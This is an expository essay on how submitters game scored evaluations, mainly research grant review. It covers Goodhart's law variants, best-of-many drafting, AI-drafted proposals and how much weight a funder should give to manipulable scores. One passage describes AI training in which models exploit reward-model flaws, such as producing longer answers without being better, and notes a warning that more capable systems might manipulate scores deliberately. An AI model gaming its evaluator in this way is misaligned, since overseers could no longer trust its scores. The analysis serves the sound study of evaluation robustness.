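# Evaluating submissions that are written to win approval

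## What happens when submitters know how they are judged

Many institutions decide what to approve by scoring submissions. Research funders score grant proposals, conferences score papers, welfare agencies score households for eligibility, and AI developers score their models' answers. Submitters can usually learn something about the scoring from published criteria, past decisions or a colleague who served on the panel, and can shape their next submission to suit. This sometimes improves the submission, but when it raises only the score, the institution approves the wrong things while its records look as good as ever. Economists, statisticians, computer scientists and AI alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) have all worked on this problem, often under different names.

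Suppose a funder receives 1,000 research proposals and has money for 200. Reviewers mark each proposal against published criteria, and the funder pays for the 200 with the highest totals. The applicants are the *submitters*. A submitter can be any person, organisation or AI system that produces the thing being judged and wants it approved. The *evaluator* consists of the reviewers, their criteria and the rule for adding up the marks. In other settings, it might be one official or a trained model. *Quality* is what the funder wants the evaluator to detect, which here is the value of the research a grant would pay for. The *score* is the number the evaluator produces, here a proposal's total marks. The funder knows the score when it decides but learns about the quality years later, if ever.

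### Improvement, gaming and fraud

*Improvement* raises a submission's score by raising its quality. For example, an applicant runs a small pilot experiment, finds that the planned measurement does not work, and redesigns the study. *Gaming* raises the score without changing the quality, as when another applicant leaves the study unchanged and pays a consultant to rewrite the text around the wording of the criteria. *Fraud* is the extreme case of gaming, in which the submitter deceives the evaluator about facts, for instance by reporting a pilot experiment that never took place.

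The law defines fraud fairly precisely. For work supported by the US Public Health Service, the rule in the Federal Register (2024) defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reporting research. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count, and a finding requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The consultant's rewrite does not break this rule. By contrast, in a case from early 2026, the US Office of Research Integrity found that a cancer researcher had falsified or fabricated data in two applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Among other things, the researcher had relabelled measurements from a cell line as measurements from tissue grown from patients' cells.

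The boundary between gaming and improvement is harder to find. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) draw it with a counterfactual question: what would this person's true quality have been if they had changed their application in this way? A change that would have raised both quality and score is improvement, and one that would have raised only the score is gaming. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, an applicant who writes more of it improves. If good engineers merely happen to write a lot of it, the same extra work is gaming, and the company cannot tell from the application which is true. The paper proves that designing a rule that induces improvement requires solving a causal inference problem.

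Miller and colleagues show that a rule can lead to improvement even when it rewards only a symptom of quality, provided that the easiest way to change the symptom is to improve the quality itself. Funders therefore can't judge a criterion only by whether it is a cause of good research. Adding a section on "anticipated difficulties" to a proposal does not make the study better, but the easiest way to write a convincing one may be to think the difficulties through. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) finds that the hard cases are those where gaming raises a score more than improvement does for the same effort. Submitters also differ in their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can raise a score by gaming. A university with a grants office has more of it than a researcher working alone.

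Better writing can raise a paper's score even when the research stays the same. In a randomised experiment reported in *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), two professional editors spent about six hours on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students. Thirty economists then each judged five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version, without knowing that any had been edited. The edited versions scored 0.2 standard deviations higher for overall quality, and the economists were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. The median economist spent four and a half minutes on a paper, so the result applies best to quick screening, and a panel that studies a proposal for a day may be harder to sway. The editing was gaming if the conference wanted good economics, but some of the gain was real if it wanted talks that people could follow.

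The evidence on professional help is thinner for grants. Müller (2026) reports in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* that some consultancies advertise success rates of 65 per cent in one European programme, about three times the average. Consultancies can pick promising clients, so the figure is weak evidence of what their writing achieves. Müller also describes strong researchers being turned down because they admitted uncertainty, while mediocre projects with detailed work plans were funded. This is testimony rather than measurement, but it draws on almost four decades as an applicant, coordinator and panel member.

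### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* traces to Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities. Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment, distinguished four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed them in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The mechanisms differ in who has to act for the score to go wrong.

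The *regressional* form arises from selection alone. Reviewers make errors, and a proposal in the top 200 is more likely than most to have been scored too high. Suppose the errors vary as much as quality does, and both follow a bell curve. The 200 proposals with the highest scores will then average about one standard deviation above the mean in quality. Judged by their scores alone, they would appear to average two, while the 200 best proposals would average 1.4. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four forms and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever score and quality are not identical. It is benign because a higher score still means a better proposal on average.

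That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same set-up, a measure equal to the goal plus an error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large differences in the goal, then higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring submissions. A mark out of ten limits how much one error can raise a proposal's score, unlike a criterion with no maximum, such as the projected number of patients who will benefit.

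Selection alone can also cause *extremal* failure. The funder chose its criteria because they correlated with quality among ordinary proposals, but that relationship may not hold at the highest scores. In a typical application, a more detailed work plan probably does indicate more thought. The most detailed plan, though, may belong to a project whose answer is already known, since such projects are the easiest to schedule month by month. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. They consider extremal failure harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden. Extremal failure gets worse with *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard anyone searches or selects for high scores. Choosing 200 proposals out of 1,000 applies fairly mild pressure, while awarding a prize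 for the single highest score applies much more. Applicants can add pressure too, for example by drafting fifty versions and submitting the one that a mock panel liked best.

The *causal* form requires someone to intervene. Suppose the funder notices that its most successful past projects came with well-organised proposals, and so it runs workshops for all applicants on how to organise one. If careful scientists write organised proposals because they are careful, the workshops will improve the organisation of proposals without making applicants more careful. Scores will rise without any gain in quality, and reviewers will learn less from how well a proposal is organised, even though nobody is trying to deceive them. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the failure to the regulator, here the funder. They give the similar example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills and so weakens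 the link between two tests that used to agree. According to Garrabrant, this form can be recognised because it disappears if one only selects cases with high scores, without intervening to produce them.

Only the *adversarial* form requires a submitter who has aims of their own and knows or guesses how the evaluator works. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this form into two kinds. In the first, the submitter already had another aim. For example, a laboratory that wants money for the work it has always done describes that work in the vocabulary of this year's priority theme. This kind is closest to the related Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. In the second kind, the funder's reward creates the behaviour. If applicants earn marks for the number of partner institutions, they will recruit partners who do little beyond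 lending their names. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

Garrabrant regards adversarial behaviour as the main mechanism behind the original Goodhart's law. Submitters can also exploit the law's other forms. If they find a region where the criteria no longer track quality, they can aim for it deliberately, whereas blind selection would reach it only by accident.

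Data from real competitions seldom show which mechanism is at work. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained the confidential proposals that two large American universities had sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They estimated from the wording of each abstract how much a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had contributed. When they compared proposals by the same investigator, heavier use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher at NIH, and with no detectable difference at NSF. Proposals with heavier use were also closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. Having a model rewrite old abstracts did not by itself produce this closeness, which suggests that the ideas had shifted along with the wording. These correlations fit two explanations: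 applicants may have been steering towards what reviewers had liked before, or the tools may have helped them plan more conventional but sounder studies.

### Faithful assessment and robustness

A funder wants its evaluator to provide both *faithful assessment* and *robustness*. Assessment is faithful when scores track quality closely for honest submissions. Robustness is how well scores still track quality once submitters have responded to the evaluation. The two goals can conflict because a feature that is informative about quality may also be easy to fake.

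Polished prose is such a feature. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposals are clearly good enough to fund, and 200 others tie for the remaining 100 grants. Half of the tied proposals have polished prose and half are rough. As long as nobody has adapted to the scoring, 60 of the polished proposals describe strong projects, as do 40 of the rough ones. A funder that breaks the tie by choosing the polished proposals gets 60 strong projects. One that draws names at random gets 50 on average, ten fewer.

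Now suppose polishing becomes cheap, and 40 applicants with weak projects and rough prose pay for it. There are then 140 polished proposals, but still only 60 of them are for strong projects, so a funder that fills its 100 places from this group gets about 43 strong projects. Ignoring prose still yields 50. The two rules do equally well if only 20 of the weak applicants pay for polishing, but the funder cannot tell how many have done so from records that date from before anyone did.

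Something like this reversal has shown up in scientific papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue when a paper had no signs of a language model, but a worse chance when it did. Review scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The study measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, which is not quite the same as polish. Its data end in June 2024, and it cannot establish cause. It is still fair evidence that a cue that once helped reviewers can come to mislead them.

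The result depends on which applicants pay for polish. If the 40 who pay have *strong* projects but rough prose, all 100 strong projects end up among the 140 polished proposals, and the funder that goes by prose gets about 71 of them. These applicants also gamed the score by the definition above, since their research did not change, but they made the score more accurate. Many of them might be scientists writing in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopting language models was associated with a 43 to 89 per cent rise in output among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24 to 46 per cent among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. So "gaming" is best read as a description of what moved the score, and whether anyone did wrong is a separate question. Miller and colleagues similarly argue that people who sort conduct into gaming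 and improvement are often making a moral judgment, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system.

Training an AI system against a score creates a similar problem. The system produces many answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Wentworth (2022) points out in *Why Agent Foundations?* that when human raters mistake bad work for good, training reinforces the mistake. This can happen without any intent on the system's part. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in which informative answers tend to be long. A model trained to predict human ratings may then score longer answers higher, and training against that model yields answers that are longer but no better. They did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial behaviour, because the systems they used were too weak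 for it, but they warned that more capable systems might manipulate the score deliberately.

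## Finding out how exposed a review is

Some reviews are much easier to game than others. Before changing its review, a funder can work out roughly how exposed it is by asking four questions: what can submitters easily change, what do they know about the evaluator, how many versions can they try, and what do they gain by passing? It helps to ask all four, because a reassuring answer to one can make another matter much less. For example, an applicant who can write a thousand versions but has no idea what reviewers like gains almost nothing from the extra versions.

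### The four questions

The funder can take its criteria one at a time and estimate how much work an applicant would need to do to gain a mark without changing the research. Rewording the aims takes an afternoon. A month-by-month timetable takes perhaps a day, and a letter from a partner institution takes a few emails. A pilot experiment takes months, unless the applicant makes up the results. These estimates go out of date. As Müller points out, a coherent work plan used to show that applicants had prepared seriously, and AI can now generate one. Müller's account also suggests that reviewers rely on such surface features when they are short of time or reviewing work far from their own field, so the criteria that are easiest to meet may count for more in practice than their official weight.

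Knowing about the evaluator helps applicants if it lets them predict a draft's score before they submit it. Published criteria, old reviews and winning proposals all make this easier. A funder could measure how much they help by asking outsiders to score some of last year's proposals using only the public documents, then comparing their scores with the panel's. If the scores agree closely, applicants can probably build a good mock panel too. And if the panel uses a commercial AI model to help with scoring, applicants may be able to buy the same model.

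The number of versions an applicant tried is harder to establish. A funder's records show how often people submit, but not how many drafts they tested privately, and a cap on submissions doesn't limit those drafts. The funder may have to ask a few applicants, or assume that anyone with a good mock panel and an easy way to produce text will use both.

A large grant can bring a promotion or a permanent job as well as money. How exposed a review is depends on how the gain from passing compares with the effort of writing one more draft. Hardly anyone would write forty versions of an application by hand for a small travel grant, but some people might for a five-year award. If each version takes only a few minutes, the travel grant starts to look worth it too.

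### Choosing the best of many drafts

Extra versions are valuable because scores contain errors. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied decision makers who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen one will tend to be too high, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it overestimates the option's value by 0.85 on average.

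This *optimiser's curse* weakens when the options differ in true value, because the best one then often wins on merit, but it weakens more slowly than the original paper reported. In a correction the following year, Smith and Winkler raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. In that case, the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time but still overestimates the chosen option on average.

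Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which in a simple case moves every estimate towards the average, and further when the estimates are noisier. A funder can adjust its scores this way, but applicants can also select before the funder sees anything. Someone who writes ten drafts and submits the one that a mock panel liked best has picked the most favourable of ten errors in the panel's judgement. The funder receives a single proposal with a good score, and its usual adjustment will be too small because the funder is assuming that the error was as likely to be negative as positive.

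For example, suppose the quality of applicants' ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The pass mark is 0.84, which the best fifth of ideas would reach if reviewers could see quality directly. One applicant has an exactly average idea and writes drafts that differ only in presentation. The effect of presentation on the score also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A draft passes only if its presentation adds at least 0.84 to the score, which is 1.68 standard deviations above the mean. About 5 per cent of drafts do this.

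Now give the applicant a copy of the grader, so that they can score every draft and submit the best one. They fail only if all the drafts fall short. With *n* drafts, the chance of passing is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.046)ⁿ, which comes to 38 per cent for 10 drafts and 99 per cent for 100. The idea is as average as it was at the start. The same calculation for better and worse ideas gives these chances:

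| Quality of the idea | One draft | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 above average | 25% | 94% | over 99% |
| Average | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| 0.5 below average | 0.4% | 4% | 31% |
| 1 below average | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

So a hundred drafts can carry a middling idea over the line but do very little for a bad one.

The most important assumption behind these figures is probably the spread of 0.5. If presentation moves scores with a standard deviation of only 0.3, the best of 100 drafts of an average idea passes 23 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 it passes about once in 750 attempts. The right value isn't obvious. In an experiment by Feld and colleagues, professional editing raised the scores of economics papers by 0.2 standard deviations, while choosing the best of ten drafts in this example gains about 0.77 on average. This makes 0.5 look high, but the experiment measured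 the average benefit of one kind of rewriting, so it is weak evidence about the gap between an applicant's luckiest draft and a typical one.

The example also assumes that the drafts are independent and that the applicant has an exact copy of the grader. A language model asked for 100 versions may well produce similar ones, which would be equivalent to far fewer than 100 independent drafts. If the mock panel's reactions to presentation have a correlation of only 0.5 with the real panel's, choosing the best of 100 drafts gives about a 32 per cent chance of passing, not 99. So what applicants know about the evaluator matters as much as how many drafts they can write.

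Finally, the pass mark stays fixed however many people pass. That is realistic for an eligibility test, but a funder with 200 grants has to raise the mark when scores go up. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 applicants each submit the best of 100 drafts while everyone else writes one. An average idea chosen from 100 drafts passes about 74 per cent of the time. Those 100 applicants win about 56 of the 200 grants, instead of the 20 they would have won with one draft each, and the average quality of funded projects falls from 1.25 to 1.17.

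If all 1,000 applicants instead choose the best of ten drafts, everyone's score rises by a similar amount and the pass mark rises with it. Presentation also depends less on luck, because people's best drafts differ less than their single drafts do. The average quality of funded projects rises to about 1.34. In a competition for a fixed number of grants, the damage to selection therefore comes mainly from some applicants searching more than others. When everyone searches equally, a lot of effort is wasted, but the scores become more accurate in this simple model.

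### Drafts have become cheaper

Until a few years ago, hardly any applicant could produce ten serious drafts. The evidence that AI has changed this is mostly indirect. Applicants often use language models, and funders receive many more applications than before.

The best data on AI use come from Qian and colleagues, whose study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. They analysed about 5,700 confidential proposals, roughly 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH, with start dates from 2021 to 2025, as well as the abstracts of about 131,000 public awards from the two agencies. Unusually, the confidential proposals include ones that failed. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, analysed more abstracts, 221,425 from NSF, NIH and the British funder UKRI, but all of them had won funding, so the sample can't be used to tell whether AI helped anyone to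 win.

Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, and compared the words in the two versions. They used this comparison to estimate the share of sentences in a later abstract that a model had altered. The estimates are fairly flat until late 2022 and rise sharply from 2023. Abstracts since then fall into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and the other with around 10 to 15 per cent of sentences altered. The main results were broadly the same when the team used other companies' models for the rewriting.

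The study also measures the shift towards recently funded work by ranking abstracts for originality, based on their distance from the agency's awards of the previous year. When the same investigator moved from light to heavy AI use (the 25th to the 75th percentile), that rank fell by about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and 4 among NIH awards. Qian and colleagues also found that heavier users had mostly stayed within their own established lines of research.

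What the grants produced helps show whether the 4-point advantage in success rates at NIH, which did not appear at NSF, was gaming. If AI had mainly been making weak projects look better, the grants it helped to win should have produced less. At NIH they produced about 5 per cent more papers in the first year or two, although with no clear increase in highly cited ones. I think this is only mild evidence against pure gaming, because a language model that helps with the proposal can also help with the papers.

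Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their design has limits. Investigators may use AI more for projects that were already safe and easy to plan, and two universities cannot represent a whole country. The share of altered sentences also does not show how many drafts someone tried. The 4-point gain is far smaller than the jump from 5 to 38 per cent in the worked example. This could mean that few applicants were searching through drafts systematically in those years, or that reviewers are harder to sway than assumed in the example.

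Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), expect grant funding to come under much more pressure from AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises their comment in *Nature*. An agent can produce a complete application from a researcher's publications, the grant criteria and past winning proposals. "The marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero," Rees said in a June 2026 webinar, covered in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). Such an agent changes the answers to three of the four questions, since it makes text easy to produce, learns what the evaluator has liked, and can produce as many versions as anyone wants.

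Rees and Wilsdon collected application numbers from 12 funders. According to RoRI, applications rose by 17 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and by 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, which implies growth of about a third in 2025 alone. The increase ranged from 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 per cent for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Wilsdon thinks generative AI probably explains a significant part of the increase. The timing fits, but the wide range suggests that local causes matter too. Science|Business, which reported success rates as low as 2 per cent in some calls of the EU's Horizon Europe programme, also says that AI is not the only factor.

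Rees also predicts "quality compression", in which AI improves the weakest proposals but not the best, so panels struggle to tell excellent ideas from adequate ones. Better writing alone would not cause this in the worked example, where equal search made good ideas easier to pick out. Compression occurs only if AI raises the scores of weak ideas more than those of strong ones, or if strong proposals are already near the top of the marking scale. Both are plausible, because a reviewer who relied on muddled writing to spot muddled thinking will lose that clue, and a panel that already gives most proposals eight or nine out of ten has little room to score better ones higher.

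The longer-term worry in Times Higher Education's report is that agents will write proposals while other agents, trained on the same material, help review them. Applicants would then have nearly the exact copy of the grader that the worked example assumed. Rees and Wilsdon do not want funders to ban AI, because they consider a ban unenforceable and say detection tools produce many false positives. They would rather funders put more weight on things an agent cannot simulate, such as a track record suited to the researcher's career stage.

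### More money or more rejections

People disagree about what makes applicants game a review. In one exchange in the comments on *How to turn money into AI safety?*, a forum post about how donors could usefully spend more on AI safety research, a commenter argued that funding many small teams works at a modest scale but stops working when a lot of money arrives. Spending a lot of money applies optimisation pressure whether or not the funder intends it, and a funder that doesn't know exactly what it is looking for ends up selecting people who are good at impressing funders.

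A reply claimed the opposite, that less money leads to more gaming. If a fixed group of people are keen to work on the problem, and each rejection makes them a little less idealistic and more focused on what grantmakers want, then gaming would be roughly proportional to the number of rejections. Less money means more rejections. At the extreme, a universal basic income would remove the pressure entirely, because people could work on whatever seemed best to them.

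The two sides disagree partly because the reply assumes a fixed pool of applicants, whereas new money tends to attract new people. *How to turn money into AI safety?* itself warns that a funder offering money with no selection process will receive a flood of pointless requests. The basic income case removes gaming only because nobody judges anything, so the funder also can't direct money to the better projects.

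More money can also mean more grants or larger ones, and the worked example gives a rough way to compare them. An applicant with a copy of the grader can keep writing drafts until one passes. For an average idea this takes about 22 drafts, so it is worthwhile if the grant is worth more to the applicant than the effort of writing them. If the grant is worth just that much, the approach is worthwhile for every idea up to 0.84 standard deviations below the pass mark, a range that includes about 30 per cent of applicants.

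Doubling the size of each grant raises this share to about 36 per cent. Doubling the *number* of grants, so that the pass mark admits the top 40 per cent of ideas, raises it only to 32 per cent. The applicant with an average idea now needs about three drafts instead of 22, as the reply would predict. But an idea half a standard deviation below average now needs 15 drafts instead of about 270, which gives its owner a reason to start searching. If the pass mark admits only the top 5 per cent, the share drops to 16 per cent, because many applicants are too far below the mark to bother. So in this model, pressure is highest at middling success rates, rather than rising in proportion to rejections.

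Both effects are small compared with that of a fall in the cost of drafting. If AI cuts the cost of a draft to a hundredth and grants stay the same, about 59 per cent of applicants gain by searching. The exact figure depends on the bell curve holding for very lucky drafts and on the pass mark staying the same, but it seems fairly safe to say that a plausible change in a funder's budget alters the incentive much less than a hundredfold change in the cost of a draft.

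The model leaves out the part of the reply about motives, and the recent surge in applications cannot settle it, because rejections and gaming would rise together whichever caused the other. If applications grow by 57 per cent and the funder still has 200 grants, its success rate falls from 20 to about 13 per cent, and some rejected applicants will respond by sending more applications. A better test would compare the next proposals of applicants who narrowly missed a grant with those of applicants who narrowly won one. If rejection leads people to imitate, the proposals from the near misses should move closer to what the funder has recently funded. Qian and colleagues already have a way to measure that distance.

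## Deciding how much weight a score should carry

A funder that finds its review easy to game can keep the same criteria and reviewers but give the scores less weight. Applicants then gain less from gaming, so they do less of it and the scores become more informative. The drawback is that the funder makes less use of the information it has collected. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze this tradeoff in a simple economic model and conclude that an evaluator should commit in advance to giving scores less weight than its own data will later seem to justify.

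### What gaming does to a score

Suppose the funder chooses the size of each award, rather than just whether to give one, and wants the size to match the quality of the project. Each applicant has a *natural action*, η (eta), which is the score their proposal would get if nothing depended on the score. In the model, η is also the quality the funder cares about, so scores would be perfectly accurate if nobody gamed them. Applicants also differ in gaming ability, γ (gamma).

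The funder announces a rule for turning the observed score *x* into an award *Y*:

Y = βx + β₀

Here β (beta) is the weight on the score and β₀ is a constant. An applicant can add *b* points to their score by gaming, at a cost of b²/(2mγ), where *m* describes how easy scores are to change in general. Each extra point raises the award by β, while the cost of one more point rises as b/(mγ). The applicant stops when the two are equal, at b = mβγ, so the funder sees

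x = η + mβγ

Gaming does no harm in this model if everyone is equally good at it. If all applicants add five points, the funder can subtract five points by adjusting β₀. But if some add ten and others add none, a score of 70 could come from a project worth 70 or from one worth 60 whose applicant added ten points. The funder can't tell these apart, and a larger β makes the problem worse because it increases the differences in gaming but not the differences in quality. Unequal searching caused a similar problem in the earlier example, where applicants chose among many drafts.

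Strategic behaviour doesn't always destroy information, though. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) reviews models that began with Michael Spence's account of education, in which able workers get more education to show employers their ability. This works because education is easier for them. The key assumption is the *single-crossing condition*: if a less able person would accept some extra effort in return for a better outcome, a more able person would strictly prefer to. Under this condition and a few others, there is an equilibrium in which people of different ability choose different amounts of education, so employers can infer ability exactly.

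For example, suppose a grant is worth 6 units of effort to any applicant, and each page of preliminary analysis takes a strong applicant 1 unit and a weak applicant 3. If the funder requires three pages, strong applicants spend 3 units to win a grant worth 6, while weak applicants would have to spend 9, so they don't apply. The funder learns exactly who is strong, but strong applicants are worse off than if the funder could see their strength directly, because they each spend 3 units proving it.

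If some of the weak applicants have a grants office that cuts their cost to 1 per page, they also send three pages. Asking for more pages would not separate them from the strong applicants, who face the same cost. Single crossing fails because applicants differ in both quality and gaming ability, while the funder sees only one number.

### The best weight in a worked example

Frankel and Kartik measure the funder's loss by the average squared difference between the award and the project's quality. If σ_η and σ_γ are the standard deviations of quality and gaming ability, ρ is the correlation between them, and the funder chooses the best constant β₀, the loss is

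(1 − β)²σ_η² + m²β⁴σ_γ² − 2(1 − β)mβ²ρσ_ησ_γ

This looks much simpler when both variances and *m* are 1 and there is no correlation:

loss = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The (1 − β)² term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the β⁴ term is the loss from rewarding gaming. The β⁴ term grows so fast because a larger β leads applicants to game more and rewards them more for each point they gain that way.

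A naive funder looks at data from before anyone gamed the scores, sees that scores match quality one for one, and sets β = 1. Its loss is 1.00, the same as if it ignored the scores and gave everyone the same award. If a funder instead refits its rule each year to the latest data, the rule settles at β ≈ 0.68, where the loss is 0.318. The best possible weight is lower, about 0.59, with a loss of 0.289.

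The loss also divides into two parts that help explain why 0.59 is better than 0.68. *Information loss* is the error that would remain if the funder made the best linear use of the scores it received. *Misallocation loss* is the extra error from using those scores in some other way.

| Rule | Weight β | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss | Total if nobody games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
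| Ignore the scores | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 | 0.168 |
| Repeatedly refitted rule | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.101 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

The refitted rule makes the best linear use of its data, so it has no misallocation loss, but the data are less informative than they could be. If the funder lowers the weight by 0.01 from the refitted value, information loss falls by about 0.006 while misallocation loss rises by only about 0.0004. Further cuts reduce the total loss until the next one would add as much misallocation loss as it removes in information loss.

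The last column shows the loss that comes with robustness. If applicants turn out to be honest, the committed rule loses 0.168 because it gives good projects too little and weak ones too much, whereas the naive rule would lose nothing.

How much a funder gains by committing to a weight depends on how widely gaming ability varies. If its variance is 0.1 instead of 1, the best weight is about 0.87, with a loss of 0.074. The naive rule has a loss of 0.10 and the refitted rule 0.078, so the funder gains little by committing. If nobody games, the loss from using the 0.87 weight is only 0.017.

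Funders rarely know this variance, and in this example underestimating it increases the loss more than overestimating it. A funder that chooses a weight of 0.87 when the variance is really 1 loses 0.587, about 0.30 more than necessary. One that chooses 0.59 when the variance is really 0.1 loses 0.180, about 0.11 more than necessary. If both variances seem equally likely, the best weight is 0.67, closer to the cautious choice of 0.59. But the cautious funder does worse than the naive rule if the variance is 0.1, so it's worth trying to estimate the variance.

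The correlation between quality and gaming ability matters too. Frankel and Kartik expect it to be positive for school tests, since well-prepared pupils often also have more help with test-taking, and negative for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. With a correlation of 0.5 in the unit-variance example, the best weight is 0.61 and the loss falls to 0.145. With −0.5, the best weight is 0.56 and the loss rises to 0.430. So here the correlation changes how well the review works much more than it changes the right weight. (If the correlation is strongly negative and there is little gaming overall, the best weight can even exceed 1, because gaming then mostly narrows the gap between good and bad submissions.)

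A funder might also value some of what makes people good at gaming, because someone who can organise a persuasive proposal may be better at running a project. Frankel and Kartik show that if the evaluator cares enough about gaming ability, the advice reverses and the best weight is higher than the refitted one. With *m* = 1 and no correlation, this happens when gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the evaluator wants to reward.

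These results cover only linear rules, in which the award rises in a straight line with the score. In slides about the paper, Frankel and Kartik (2020) say that nonlinear rules would typically do better, but that linear ones are simpler and easier to commit to. A real funder therefore shouldn't treat the precise weights as recommendations. The argument for going somewhat below the refitted weight seems sturdier, since it depends only on the score becoming less informative as it is rewarded more strongly.

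### Keeping to the lower weight

Suppose the funder adopts the weight of 0.59 and, after a year, checks its scores against how the projects turned out. It finds a slope of about 0.74. The funder seems to have been undervaluing its scores, and an analyst who didn't know why the weight was set lower would recommend raising it.

The analyst would be right about the proposals already submitted, since applying a weight of 0.74 to them cuts the loss from 0.289 to 0.258. But the scores were informative only because applicants expected them to count for less. If the funder keeps the weight at 0.74, the next applicants will game the scores more, and the loss will rise to about 0.370.

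Some evaluators seem to react to gaming after it has happened. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool made letters more closely tailored to job posts, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks immediately fell by 52 per cent, with a larger fall among experienced employers. Employers turned to workers' job histories instead. This is roughly what refitting looks like in practice, although callbacks measure how employers treated the letters, not whether they hired better people.

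Machine-learning researchers call this cycle *performative prediction*: a model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a rule *stable* if refitting it to the data it produces would leave it unchanged, and shows that repeated refitting reaches a stable rule if the data do not respond too sharply. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) stresses that stable rules are generally not optimal, and vice versa, as with 0.68 and 0.59 here.

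Refitting may also fail to settle on a weight. In the unit-variance example, a funder that starts with the naive weight of 1 moves to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and gradually approaches 0.68. If the standard deviation of gaming ability is 3 instead of 1, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. In years when scores count for a lot, applicants game them heavily, so the funder almost stops using them. Applicants then stop gaming, the scores look reliable again, and the funder goes back to giving them a high weight.

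A funder could keep its commitment more easily by building the reduction into its refitting procedure. In the unit-variance example, if it always uses about 80 per cent of the slope it estimates, its weight settles at 0.59. With the smaller gaming variance of 0.1, the right fraction is about 93 per cent. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) generalizes this idea by adding a penalty to retraining so that it ends at an optimal rule. The funder still has to estimate how strongly people game, but its staff no longer have to override the estimated slope every year.

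Updating less often may also help, because it gives applicants time to adapt to a rule they expect to last. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) finds that the relative speed of updating can determine which side in effect moves first. But in some of the paper's regression models, both sides lose less when the evaluator updates quickly and so responds to applicants instead of leading them.

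All this assumes that applicants respond to one funder's rule. Suppose ten funders use the same score, say a researcher's citation count, and applicants respond to the average weight. All ten start at the refitted weight of 0.68. If one of them lowers its weight to 0.59, the average hardly changes, so applicants game the score almost as much as before. That funder's decisions get worse, with its loss rising from 0.318 to 0.326, while the other nine make slightly better decisions and their losses fall to 0.312.

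This is why Frankel and Kartik expect the refitted rule to prevail in a competitive market. A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to banks that don't, and the same goes for colleges and test results. They suggest that government intervention or collusion could make allocations more accurate. An agreement among funders to limit the weight of citation counts would be a fairly benign form of such collusion.

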